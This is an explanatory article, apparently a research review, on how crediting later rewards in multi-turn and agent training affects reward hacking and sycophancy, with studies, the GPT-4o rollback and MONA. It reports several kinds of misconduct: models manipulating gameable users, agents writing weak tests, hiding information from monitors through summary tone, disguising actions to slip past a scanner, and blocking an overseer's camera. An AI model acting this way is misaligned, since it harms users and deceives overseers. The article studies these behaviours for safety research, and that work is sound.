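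The filter detected harmful replies more reliably in therapy conversations and political questions. Even there, the model could learn to give harmful replies from borderline conversations that passed the filter. Williams and colleagues tried four versions of the filter, and none was clearly best. They also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, which improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data.

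### Targeting two users in a hundred

Because most people would not approve of a chatbot encouraging a drinking problem, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy task with a mixture of users. "Gameable" users rated such encouragement highly, while the others preferred sound advice. Each user came with a short profile, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

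When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The labelling step may help explain how so few users had such an effect. Only the top-rated sixteenth of conversations (about 6%) count as thumbs-up, so if gameable users gave the highest ratings, they could supply up to a third of the positive examples.

This model's scores on public tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity were the same as before training, because those tests contain few cues that would trigger the behaviour. When the researchers let a similar model reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice in its reasoning as good for the user.

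In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the profiles differed only in whether the person liked red or blue things. The model still learned to target the gameable users, and did so faster than when their profiles included the word "gullible". Williams and colleagues suggest that the word may have made the model more careful.

Two more follow-ups removed the profiles. In one, the opening messages contained only faint clues, and the model struggled to tell the groups apart when it had one reply but not when it had two. In the other, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could identify gameable users only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

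The test with faint clues compares two conversation lengths within one environment, but it doesn't isolate the effect of crediting earlier replies for later rewards. A second turn adds a later reward, but it also gives the model more information about the user. Even a model trained with γ = 0 could adapt its second reply to the user's second message.

### Ten steps did no more harm than two

Williams and colleagues also trained over as many as ten steps. Training was unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They concluded that their method did not optimise well enough at that length, and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

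This is weak evidence against an effect of length, because we can't tell from a run that failed to learn what a successful one would have learned. The labelling method probably made learning harder because it gives ten replies a single label. GRPO on whole trajectories has the same drawback.

The main experiments also can't settle whether assigning credit over more turns makes models game users' feedback more. The four environments differ in subject, users and feedback as well as in length, and the two with a single reply produced some of the worst behaviour. The study provides much firmer evidence that models learn to game this feedback in the first place.

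Williams and colleagues simulated all their users, and training a model to manipulate real ones would be hard to justify. They point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which RLHF led models to mislead human raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

### A counsellor trained on one reply or four

Researchers at the health company Sword Health came closer to a direct comparison in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, from October 2026. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model that predicts which reply a clinical psychologist would prefer. In one run, the counsellor wrote a single reply to a stored conversation. In another, it wrote up to four replies to a patient played by a language model. The reward model scored each of these replies, and every reply received the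 average score as its reward.

The researchers tracked quality with MindEval, an outside test in which the counsellor talks to simulated patients for ten turns and a judge scores the counsellor from 1 to 6. In the single-reply run, the reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. In the multi-turn run, the reward also rose while quality fell.

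Reward hacking still set in during the multi-turn run, even though the reward model's input included the counsellor's earlier replies. That context might have led it to give lower scores to repetitive replies, such as those opening with "Okay", which grew from almost none to about 60% of replies during single-reply training.

Every few training steps, another language model reviewed recent conversations and described bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. It listed 20 habits in the single-reply run and 13 in the multi-turn run. The lists partly overlap, but the multi-turn list also includes calling a patient's idea "clever" when the patient had only agreed to something minor, and ending with a stock question asking whether there was anything else to discuss.

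Praise could have steered patients by making them easier to help later, but it could also have scored well in the reply that contained it. Neither list would let us distinguish these explanations. The reviewing model was told to describe only faults that a judge could recognise in a single reply, so it would probably have missed a strategy that became visible only several turns later. The reward also came from a model of psychologists' preferences, and the patient's satisfaction didn't count directly.

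Penalizing each listed habit in the reward raised the final MindEval score from 3.37 to 3.80 in single-reply training and also kept quality high in the multi-turn run. Retraining the reward model in advance, with about 15,000 extra comparisons that favoured replies without the bad habits, worked less well. The counsellor still found exploits, most of them new. The booking assistant had done something similar when the filter blocked its lies.

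Extending credit from one reply to four neither prevented reward hacking nor clearly made it worse. The two runs also differed in that the counsellor wrote its own earlier turns only in the multi-turn run. A cleaner test would change only γ, keep the simulator, judge and conversation length the same, and check whether users got what they first asked for.

### Choosing replies that keep people talking

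Companies can also base rewards on what users do. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) used the length of conversations on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K = 2, the first eight replies in a ten-reply conversation count as engaging and the last two don't.

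They trained small reward models on labels like these, using data from up to 24 million replies. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on novels, then wrote four candidate replies at each turn, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

The chatbot's parameters never changed, so this was not reinforcement learning. But choosing replies by predicting what the user will do later creates a similar incentive, as it does for the video recommender Carroll and colleagues analysed. Any reply that keeps people talking scores well, whether it interests them or makes them feel guilty about leaving.

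In a 30-day test, Irvine and colleagues compared three versions of the reward model. They reported results as changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

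The version that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back a month later, so conversation length is an imperfect predictor of whether users return. Looking further ahead helped only slightly. Setting K to 2 worked better than 1, but 4 and 8 brought no further gain, possibly because a single reply has little influence on whether someone leaves eight messages later, which would make the extra lookahead mostly noise.

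Irvine and colleagues show that selecting for engagement changes how real people behave. They assume that people who stay longer are enjoying themselves, and they report no check on what the chatbot said to keep them there. Many people open a chatbot app to chat, so a longer conversation may be what they wanted. Without a measure of what users wanted, we can't tell from the results whether the chatbot entertained them well or steered them.

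### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case in deployment is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the ratings contributed.

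Results on standard tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the model.

The company's account suggests that the credit horizon was, if anything, too short. In the training it describes, the model answers a prompt and reward signals rate the answer, much as in early RLHF. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and will give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A flattered user clicks thumbs-up immediately, and any regret comes later, as it did for the customers who bought televisions in the simulated shop.

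Press reports complicate this remedy. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for an investigation that ran in Malaysia's The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the Times found that the share of users who returned each day and each week had become a key measure of success at ChatGPT. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the Times as reporting that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had raised concerns about a model that was too eager to prolong conversations, but the company overruled the team when tests showed that users kept coming back.

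Whether a user returns the next day or week is a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up, but it also favoured the flattering model. A user who returns every day because the chatbot agrees with all their beliefs counts as a success by both measures. "Long-term satisfaction" could have the same weakness, depending on how OpenAI measures it.

The reports describe return visits as a reason to release a model, but they don't say that OpenAI used them as a training reward. Choosing between finished versions on that basis still favours whatever brings people back. The flattery also began weeks before the April update. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was already receiving emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had.

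### Late failures in finished models

Sycophancy in current models tends to appear late in a conversation, which might look like a result of multi-turn training. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A simulated user sent five messages and pressed for an answer that the evidence didn't support. In their example, a team lead wants the model to agree that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The models failed in 26% to 64% of the 390 conversations that tested for sycophancy.

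For each failure, a judge model quoted the sentence that showed it most clearly. Of these sentences, 94% came after the first reply, and more than half came from the last two replies. If they were spread evenly over five replies, 80% would come after the first, so the tilt towards later replies is real but smaller than the 94% figure makes it look.

The design of the test explains at least part of why the failures appear late. The simulated user keeps pressing in each message, and a model can't give way to pressure before any arrives. Giving way to pressure appeared in the first reply only 2% of the time, compared with 17% for judgements that favoured the user from the outset. The judge also quoted the clearest failure, which may not have been the earliest. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on how late the failures begin.

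In these conversations, the user tries to change the model's position. A model that gives in may earn a better rating, but it hasn't changed what the user wants. The study also tested only finished models, so it can't show whether training caused the failures. Training on single replies could produce the same pattern if it taught a model to agree with any opinion in the transcript, since a user who has insisted four times has made that opinion very clear.

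A system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first cut Gemini's failure rate from 64.4% to 7.4%, and every other model improved too. The remaining failures were just as concentrated in later replies as without the prompt. But Gemini also became colder, and its failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8% in the 110 conversations that tested whether a model properly acknowledged the user's feelings and choices. A training reward that penalized every sign of agreement might have the same side effect.

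### How much sycophancy comes before preference training

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on RLHF and similar methods, because human raters and reward models often prefer agreeable replies. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three families of small open models whose developers had published a checkpoint after each stage of training. The table gives sycophancy scores in percent, averaged here over the three families.

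| Test | After pretraining | After imitating written answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's opinions | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Drops a correct answer when challenged | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |

On the first two tests, most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned to imitate written answers. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons between a model and a test, by 4.2 points on average. Two of the three model families also had a later stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In one of them, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during that stage, a larger increase than preference training produced in any comparison.

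The third test is the most similar to the conversations in FIGS, because it challenges a correct answer with up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals. Models did worst on this test straight after pretraining, and fine-tuning made them steadier. That comparison is less reliable because models that had only been pretrained often wrote incoherent answers, which the researchers had to filter out.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. In each model, they identified a pattern of internal activity that increased sycophancy when strengthened and reduced it when weakened, then measured how strongly each dataset activated that pattern. In every model family, the four datasets that activated it most strongly came from supervised fine-tuning. They call this suggestive, because a dataset can activate the pattern without having caused the sycophancy.

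Their results make it risky to blame reward training when a finished model is sycophantic. But the preference stage in these models used DPO or a close relative, which assigns no credit across turns, and none of the three tests measured whether a model had changed what a user wanted. The results also don't undercut the experiment on simulated thumbs-up, in which Williams and colleagues measured the same model before and after training and found that its harmful behaviour increased as the ratings rose.

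## Agents with tools: longer episodes and multi-step reward hacking

In a chat, a model can make later rewards easier to get mainly by changing the user. An agent, meaning a model that does tasks such as searching the web or editing code, may work for dozens of turns without hearing from anyone, but its later turns depend on the files, tests and notes it writes. Small agent tasks have been used for a test that the counsellor study lacked, one that changes only how credit is assigned and keeps the task the same.

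### Longer replies, then longer episodes

Episodes first got longer within a single reply. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 train on problems with checkable answers and write long chains of reasoning before they answer, but each reply earns one reward, so the problem remains a contextual bandit. Chung, Du and Fu noted in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that most methods for training reasoning still worked this way.

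Tools changed the structure of the episode. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pattern for agents that answer questions by searching. The model reasons about the question, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it writes an answer. Because the tool's output comes from outside the model, training adjusts only the probabilities of the text the model wrote. Training requires a question, the right answer, a reliable way to check the model's answer against it, and a cap on the number of steps or the time, but no demonstrations of how to find the answer.

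Agents that write code follow the same pattern. Suppose an online shop charges tax twice on discounted items, and an agent has to fix the fault. An episode might go like this:

1. The agent searches the code for the word "tax" and finds the file that calculates prices.
2. It reads the file.
3. It runs the shop's existing tests. They all pass, so none of them covers the fault.
4. It writes a new test for a discounted item whose correct price it has worked out. The test fails, as it should.
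5. It changes the price calculation. The new test passes, but an old test about refunds now fails.
6. It reads the refund code, finds that it relied on the faulty calculation, and corrects it.
7. It runs all the tests again, and they pass.
8. It announces that the job is done.

The training program then runs its own tests, which the agent has never seen, and gives a reward of 1 if they pass. In that case, with γ = 1, all eight turns have a return of 1, including step 4, where the agent wrote a new test and received no immediate reward. With a credit horizon of zero, training would reinforce only the announcement.

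### What the extra turns gained

In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2025), Kalyan and Andrews trained a 14-billion-parameter model to search legal documents. It answered 85% of questions correctly, compared with 78% for the much larger frontier models of the time. They also limited the number of turns in both training and testing, and found that agents did better when allowed more turns. But agents with more turns can also read more documents, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from crediting early searches with the final reward.

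Chung and colleagues used only slightly longer episodes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 maths questions and gave it a random number of attempts at each, from one to five. After a wrong answer, the model received a message saying that the answer was wrong and how many attempts remained. A right answer earned a reward of 1 on any attempt, so earlier mistakes did not reduce the reward. They trained a second copy on the same questions with one attempt each. The figures are average accuracy on five maths tests, in percent.

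| Attempts in training | One attempt in the test | Two attempts in the test |
|---|---|---|
| One | 42.3 | 43.2 |
| One to five | 45.6 | 52.5 |

A second attempt raised the score of the model trained to recover from mistakes from 45.6 to 52.5, a gain of 6.9 points, but added only 0.9 points for the other model. The 6.9-point gain doesn't measure the benefit of multi-attempt training, because both scores come from the same trained model. With one attempt each, the multi-attempt model led by about 3 points, but this lead is uncertain. In Chung and colleagues' breakdown, it did better on two of the five tests, worse on two and equally well on the last. Its lead on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, was two problems. The test was also easier than most real uses, where a user often can't tell the model that its answer is wrong.

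Longer episodes can also make a model worse. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) follows a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to use a tool on maths problems, in episodes capped at eight steps. Its accuracy peaked at 38.95% after 200 training steps, then fell to 26.64% by step 500, below the 35% of a model that used no tools. After the peak, the share of tool calls that ran successfully fell from 69% to less than half. Wrong answers came to use 2.0 calls on average, up from 1.1, while right answers still used about 1.2. The paper treats this as a credit assignment problem, which turn-level advantages are supposed to prevent.

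Even when training succeeds, a reward for correctness alone does not discourage unnecessary tool calls. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) found that the number of searches per training batch rose from about 320 to over 370 under ordinary GRPO. When training also taught the model to recognise what it already knew, the number stayed at around 290 to 300.

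Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher*, an agent from 2025 that searches the web, dealt with this through the discount. If an attempt with T steps succeeds, step i receives

r × γ^(T−i),

where r is the reward for the outcome, so the agent learns to prefer the shorter route. The risk, as on the phone-app tasks, is a loss of accuracy on tasks that need many steps.

Some training makes agents succeed more often and take fewer actions. *ViStep-RL* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that works from images. On 200 test tasks, it succeeded 27 more times than a version trained only by imitation, and took 15.0 actions per task, compared with 15.8 for the imitation-only version.

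### How long the training episodes are

Published figures for episode length are patchy, and most describe small research models. The maths agent had at most eight steps, and the visual agent took about 15 actions and 67 seconds. The software-fixing set-up that Zhang cites averaged 64 turns.

Reports on larger models tend to focus on what the finished model can do. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes new algorithms for learning asynchronously from long interactions. Asynchronous updates don't wait for the slowest episodes to finish, which matters when one episode takes a minute and another takes hours. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) presents a model that splits a task among copies of itself working in parallel. The Kimi team at Moonshot AI reports that reinforcement learning taught the model to direct up to 100 sub-agents over as many as 1,500 coordinated steps.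 Spread evenly, that would be 15 steps each, so the total is a poor guide to the length of any one chain of decisions.

The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, also limits episode length. According to Kimi, the later Kimi K3 has a window of 1 million tokens. That would fit 500 turns of 2,000 tokens each, but its size doesn't show that training episodes filled it.

Deployed agents often run for longer than the episodes they were trained on. Li and colleagues explain that many research systems use one model to plan, another to assign the work, and several others to do it. Training the whole system at once is not yet practical, so most researchers train only the planner, connected directly to a few tools. This makes the episodes shorter and their results less variable.

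Two remarks from the summer of 2026 have circulated as evidence about the largest developers. The first comes from a podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, with Rohin Shah, head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Shah said developers were not going to train over year-long trajectories, but maybe "over a week or a month at most". Wiblin, the host, gave a tighter limit in the written introduction to the episode, saying that reinforcement learning runs "over a week at most" for now. Shah was making an informed guess about the upper limit of what developers will do, not reporting a measurement.

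Shah argued that a model that learns to cheat over week-long episodes would most naturally learn to seek a high score by the end of the week, which is far from wanting to take over the world. Shah accepted that the habit might generalise to longer-term goals, but didn't expect this by default. Carlsmith, who worries about month-long episodes, starts from the same assumption but gives more weight to that generalisation.

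The other remark comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post of 20 July about an internal model that had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The post mentions models whose actions may unfold "over hours, days, or even weeks". This describes models at work, so even next to Shah's week it doesn't show that OpenAI trains over longer episodes than Google DeepMind expects anyone to. OpenAI says that it trained this model for long-running tasks but doesn't say how long the training episodes were. A model can keep working for much longer than its training episodes lasted, just as the first chat assistants held long conversations after training on single replies.

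Running a model for longer than it ran in training also causes problems. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Training them to remember instructions produced a model that followed them for longer.

### What an agent sets up for its later self

An agent's state includes the transcript and everything it has changed on the computer. It can return to a file it saved a hundred turns earlier. This makes long tasks possible, but it also gives the agent ways to make later rewards easier to get. The examples here are invented and continue the shop's tax problem.

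| What the agent leaves behind | Honest use | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A test that fails until someone fixes the fault | Tests that almost any code would pass |
| Notes | A list of the files already checked | An unchecked guess written down as a fact |
| A summary of earlier work | The customer's instructions and the remaining jobs | The same summary without an awkward instruction |
| Data files | Saved results of a slow calculation | An answer copied from somewhere off limits |

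Whether the misuse increases the agent's reward depends on where the reward comes from. The shop's agent would gain nothing from writing weak tests, because the training program ran its own. It would gain a lot if its reward depended on passing the tests it had written, or if the judge's only description of the task was the agent's summary.

When a transcript grows too long for the context window, an agent can write a summary and continue from that. Summaries are hard to score in isolation because it may become clear only fifty turns later which details matter, so it makes sense to credit the summary with later rewards. But this would also reinforce a summary that dropped an instruction not to touch the refund code, if ignoring the instruction made the hidden tests easier to pass. Nobody reading the final code would see that the summary had left out the instruction. An agent can also lose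 an instruction by accident, as OpenAI's models did, and a single transcript may not show whether an omission was accidental or reinforced by training.

OpenAI's post describes a similar problem with checking steps one at a time. When a scanner blocked the internal model's attempt to get at other systems' private solutions, the model disguised what it was doing so that the scanner no longer reacted. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable when the whole sequence is not. The company paused the model and built a monitor that reads the entire trajectory and can halt the session for the user to inspect. These incidents happened while the model was in use, and OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether credit from later steps had taught it the behaviour.

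Farquhar and colleagues call a strategy "multi-step reward hacking" if it earns a high return in a way the designers wouldn't want and needs at least two steps that are useless as a hack on their own. For example, writing weak tests achieves nothing unless the agent later writes code that only has to pass them. Writing code that looks up the expected answer to each test is a single-step hack. Steering a user so that a later reply scores better is a multi-step hack.

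### MONA: the same task with shorter credit

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) credits each step only with its own reward and an overseer's approval of its expected effects. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same scores at every step and differed only in how they assigned credit. The two language-model environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each.

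**Code with self-written tests.** The agent reads a description of a programming problem and writes ten tests for it. Another language model scores the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. The agent then writes the code, and its score is the share of its own tests that the code passes. The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the code, which makes the incentive easy to work out. Suppose both sets of tests below are correct, and the scores are invented:

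| Tests | Score for tests, weighted | Score for code | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Too simple | 0.09 | 1.0 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training favours the simple tests by 0.4. Even a reviewer who noticed the problem and gave the simple tests a score of zero would reduce that advantage by only 0.09. Under MONA, the two sets of tests score the same, so the agent has no reason to make the next step easier.

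In ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced very simple tests and higher scores in training, but the code did worse on good tests the agent had never seen. MONA's agent scored lower in training but wrote better code. Both agents tried writing very simple tests at some point during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

Farquhar and colleagues had to create the conditions for this. Gemini was already good at these problems, so they left room for training to improve it by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write wrong solutions. In early versions of the task, the model rarely tried the trick, and ordinary training then turned out safe as well.

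In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent first rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention of it. The agent then accepts or rejects the application, seeing only the rewritten version. The applications were made up so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that conveyed the nationality in its rewrite without the monitor detecting it would therefore score better than an honest one could.

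Ordinary training taught the agent to pass the applicant's nationality to the second step through the tone of its summaries. The monitor reported almost nothing, but the agent scored above the honest limit, the best score possible without knowing the nationality. One summary of a Welsh teacher's application described her expenses as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary said the same figures left very little disposable income and needed careful thought. Across the test applications, swapping the nationality badly hurt the ordinary agent's score but didn't change the score of the agent trained with MONA, which was about at the honest limit.

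The agent may learn to hide information even without a monitor's penalty. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone of the summary. They suspect that the model's earlier safety training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality openly, so hints were easier to learn. Andy Arditi and co-authors later found hidden signals in a variant of the task with no monitor.

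In their main experiments on the Camera Dropbox grid, where agents with a long horizon blocked the camera, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best strategy exactly. They also trained small neural networks with PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from their published data: 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour for ordinary training, against 0% and 99.9% for MONA. In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started from an agent that already blocked the camera, and MONA training removed that behaviour, so MONA's safety in this grid didn't depend on the agent never having discovered the hack.

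A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes by hiding their limits in the size of their opening bids, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers think that longer episodes and two agents learning at once made the training too hard.

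These experiments show that assigning credit over more steps can cause reward hacking, since nothing else differed between the runs. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen, because Farquhar and colleagues built each task around an available hack that increased reward.

### What the approval may depend on

The guarantee fails if the approval is based on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by passing each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and using the outcome of its decision as the approval. The agent again learned to hide hints of the nationality in the summary, because the frozen copy responded to the same hints.

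They rank the possible sources of approval from the safest to the least safe.

| What the approval rests on | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer's forecast of finishing the job personally from here | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer's forecast of how useful the step is to the agent | Misses benefits that the overseer can't foresee |
| A forecast by a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a hack and count it as a success |
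| A simulation in which the overseer finishes the job | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| A simulation in which the agent finishes the job | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| What really happened | The same as ordinary training |

The MONA researchers used forecasts of usefulness in their main experiments, and they expect this to be the right choice in many cases. Several chat methods are near the bottom of the table. For example, Wu and colleagues scored replies using simulated continuations in which the agent finishes the task. Such methods train on one reply at a time, but they lose most of the protection that MONA's short horizon is meant to provide.

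### What it costs

In principle, MONA can do better than the overseer. Suppose that an expert supplies the approval, and that it equals the return the expert would expect from the next state onwards. The step's total reward is then

(own reward) + V_expert(next state) = Q_expert(state, action).

An agent that always picks the step with the highest Q_expert does at least as well as the expert from every state, and if the expert is perfect, so is the agent. Jiang and colleagues rely on the same proof for improving single replies.

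An agent trained with MONA can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised how good it was only after the game. An overseer approving moves would have marked it down. In Go, giving up such moves has no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. The same is nearly true of the shop's tax fault if the hidden tests are thorough. When the reward is a poor measure of what people want, as with the self-written tests, a surprising strategy is more likely to be a hack, and the agent may lose nothing by giving it up.

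For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend monitoring for reward hacking and fixing it when it appears, rather than using MONA. They expect this approach to stop working as agents become more capable, partly because ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade detection.

Heath, an independent researcher, tested the effect of less accurate approval in Camera Dropbox by replacing the exact approval scores with two simple classifiers that scored each step. One predicted the chance that the agent would behave as intended, the other predicted the chance that it would hack, and the approval was the first minus the second. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval.

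That result is hard to interpret. Heath trained for 768 to 3,072 steps, while the original runs took about a million, and most settings had a single run. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, as Heath points out, so longer training could have led to good behaviour or to blocked cameras. The classifiers also needed examples labelled as hacking, so the test assumed that somebody could already recognise the hack, whereas MONA is mainly attractive because it should work when the overseer can't.

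No published experiment has tested MONA on agents like those of 2026. The language-model tasks had two steps, fewer than the smallest research agents now take, and only the grid had longer episodes. Approval would also take a lot of work at that scale. One run of the hidden tests scored all eight turns of the shop's episode, but MONA would need a forecast for each turn, so an episode with hundreds of turns would need hundreds of forecasts. Language models could supply them, but the agent could then learn to write steps that look useful to the model judging them, a single-step hack that MONA does not prevent.

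Developers could reduce the number of forecasts by making each step larger, but the protection works only between steps, so a step that covers an hour of work could contain an entire hack. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and admit that nobody knows how small that would be for very capable agents.
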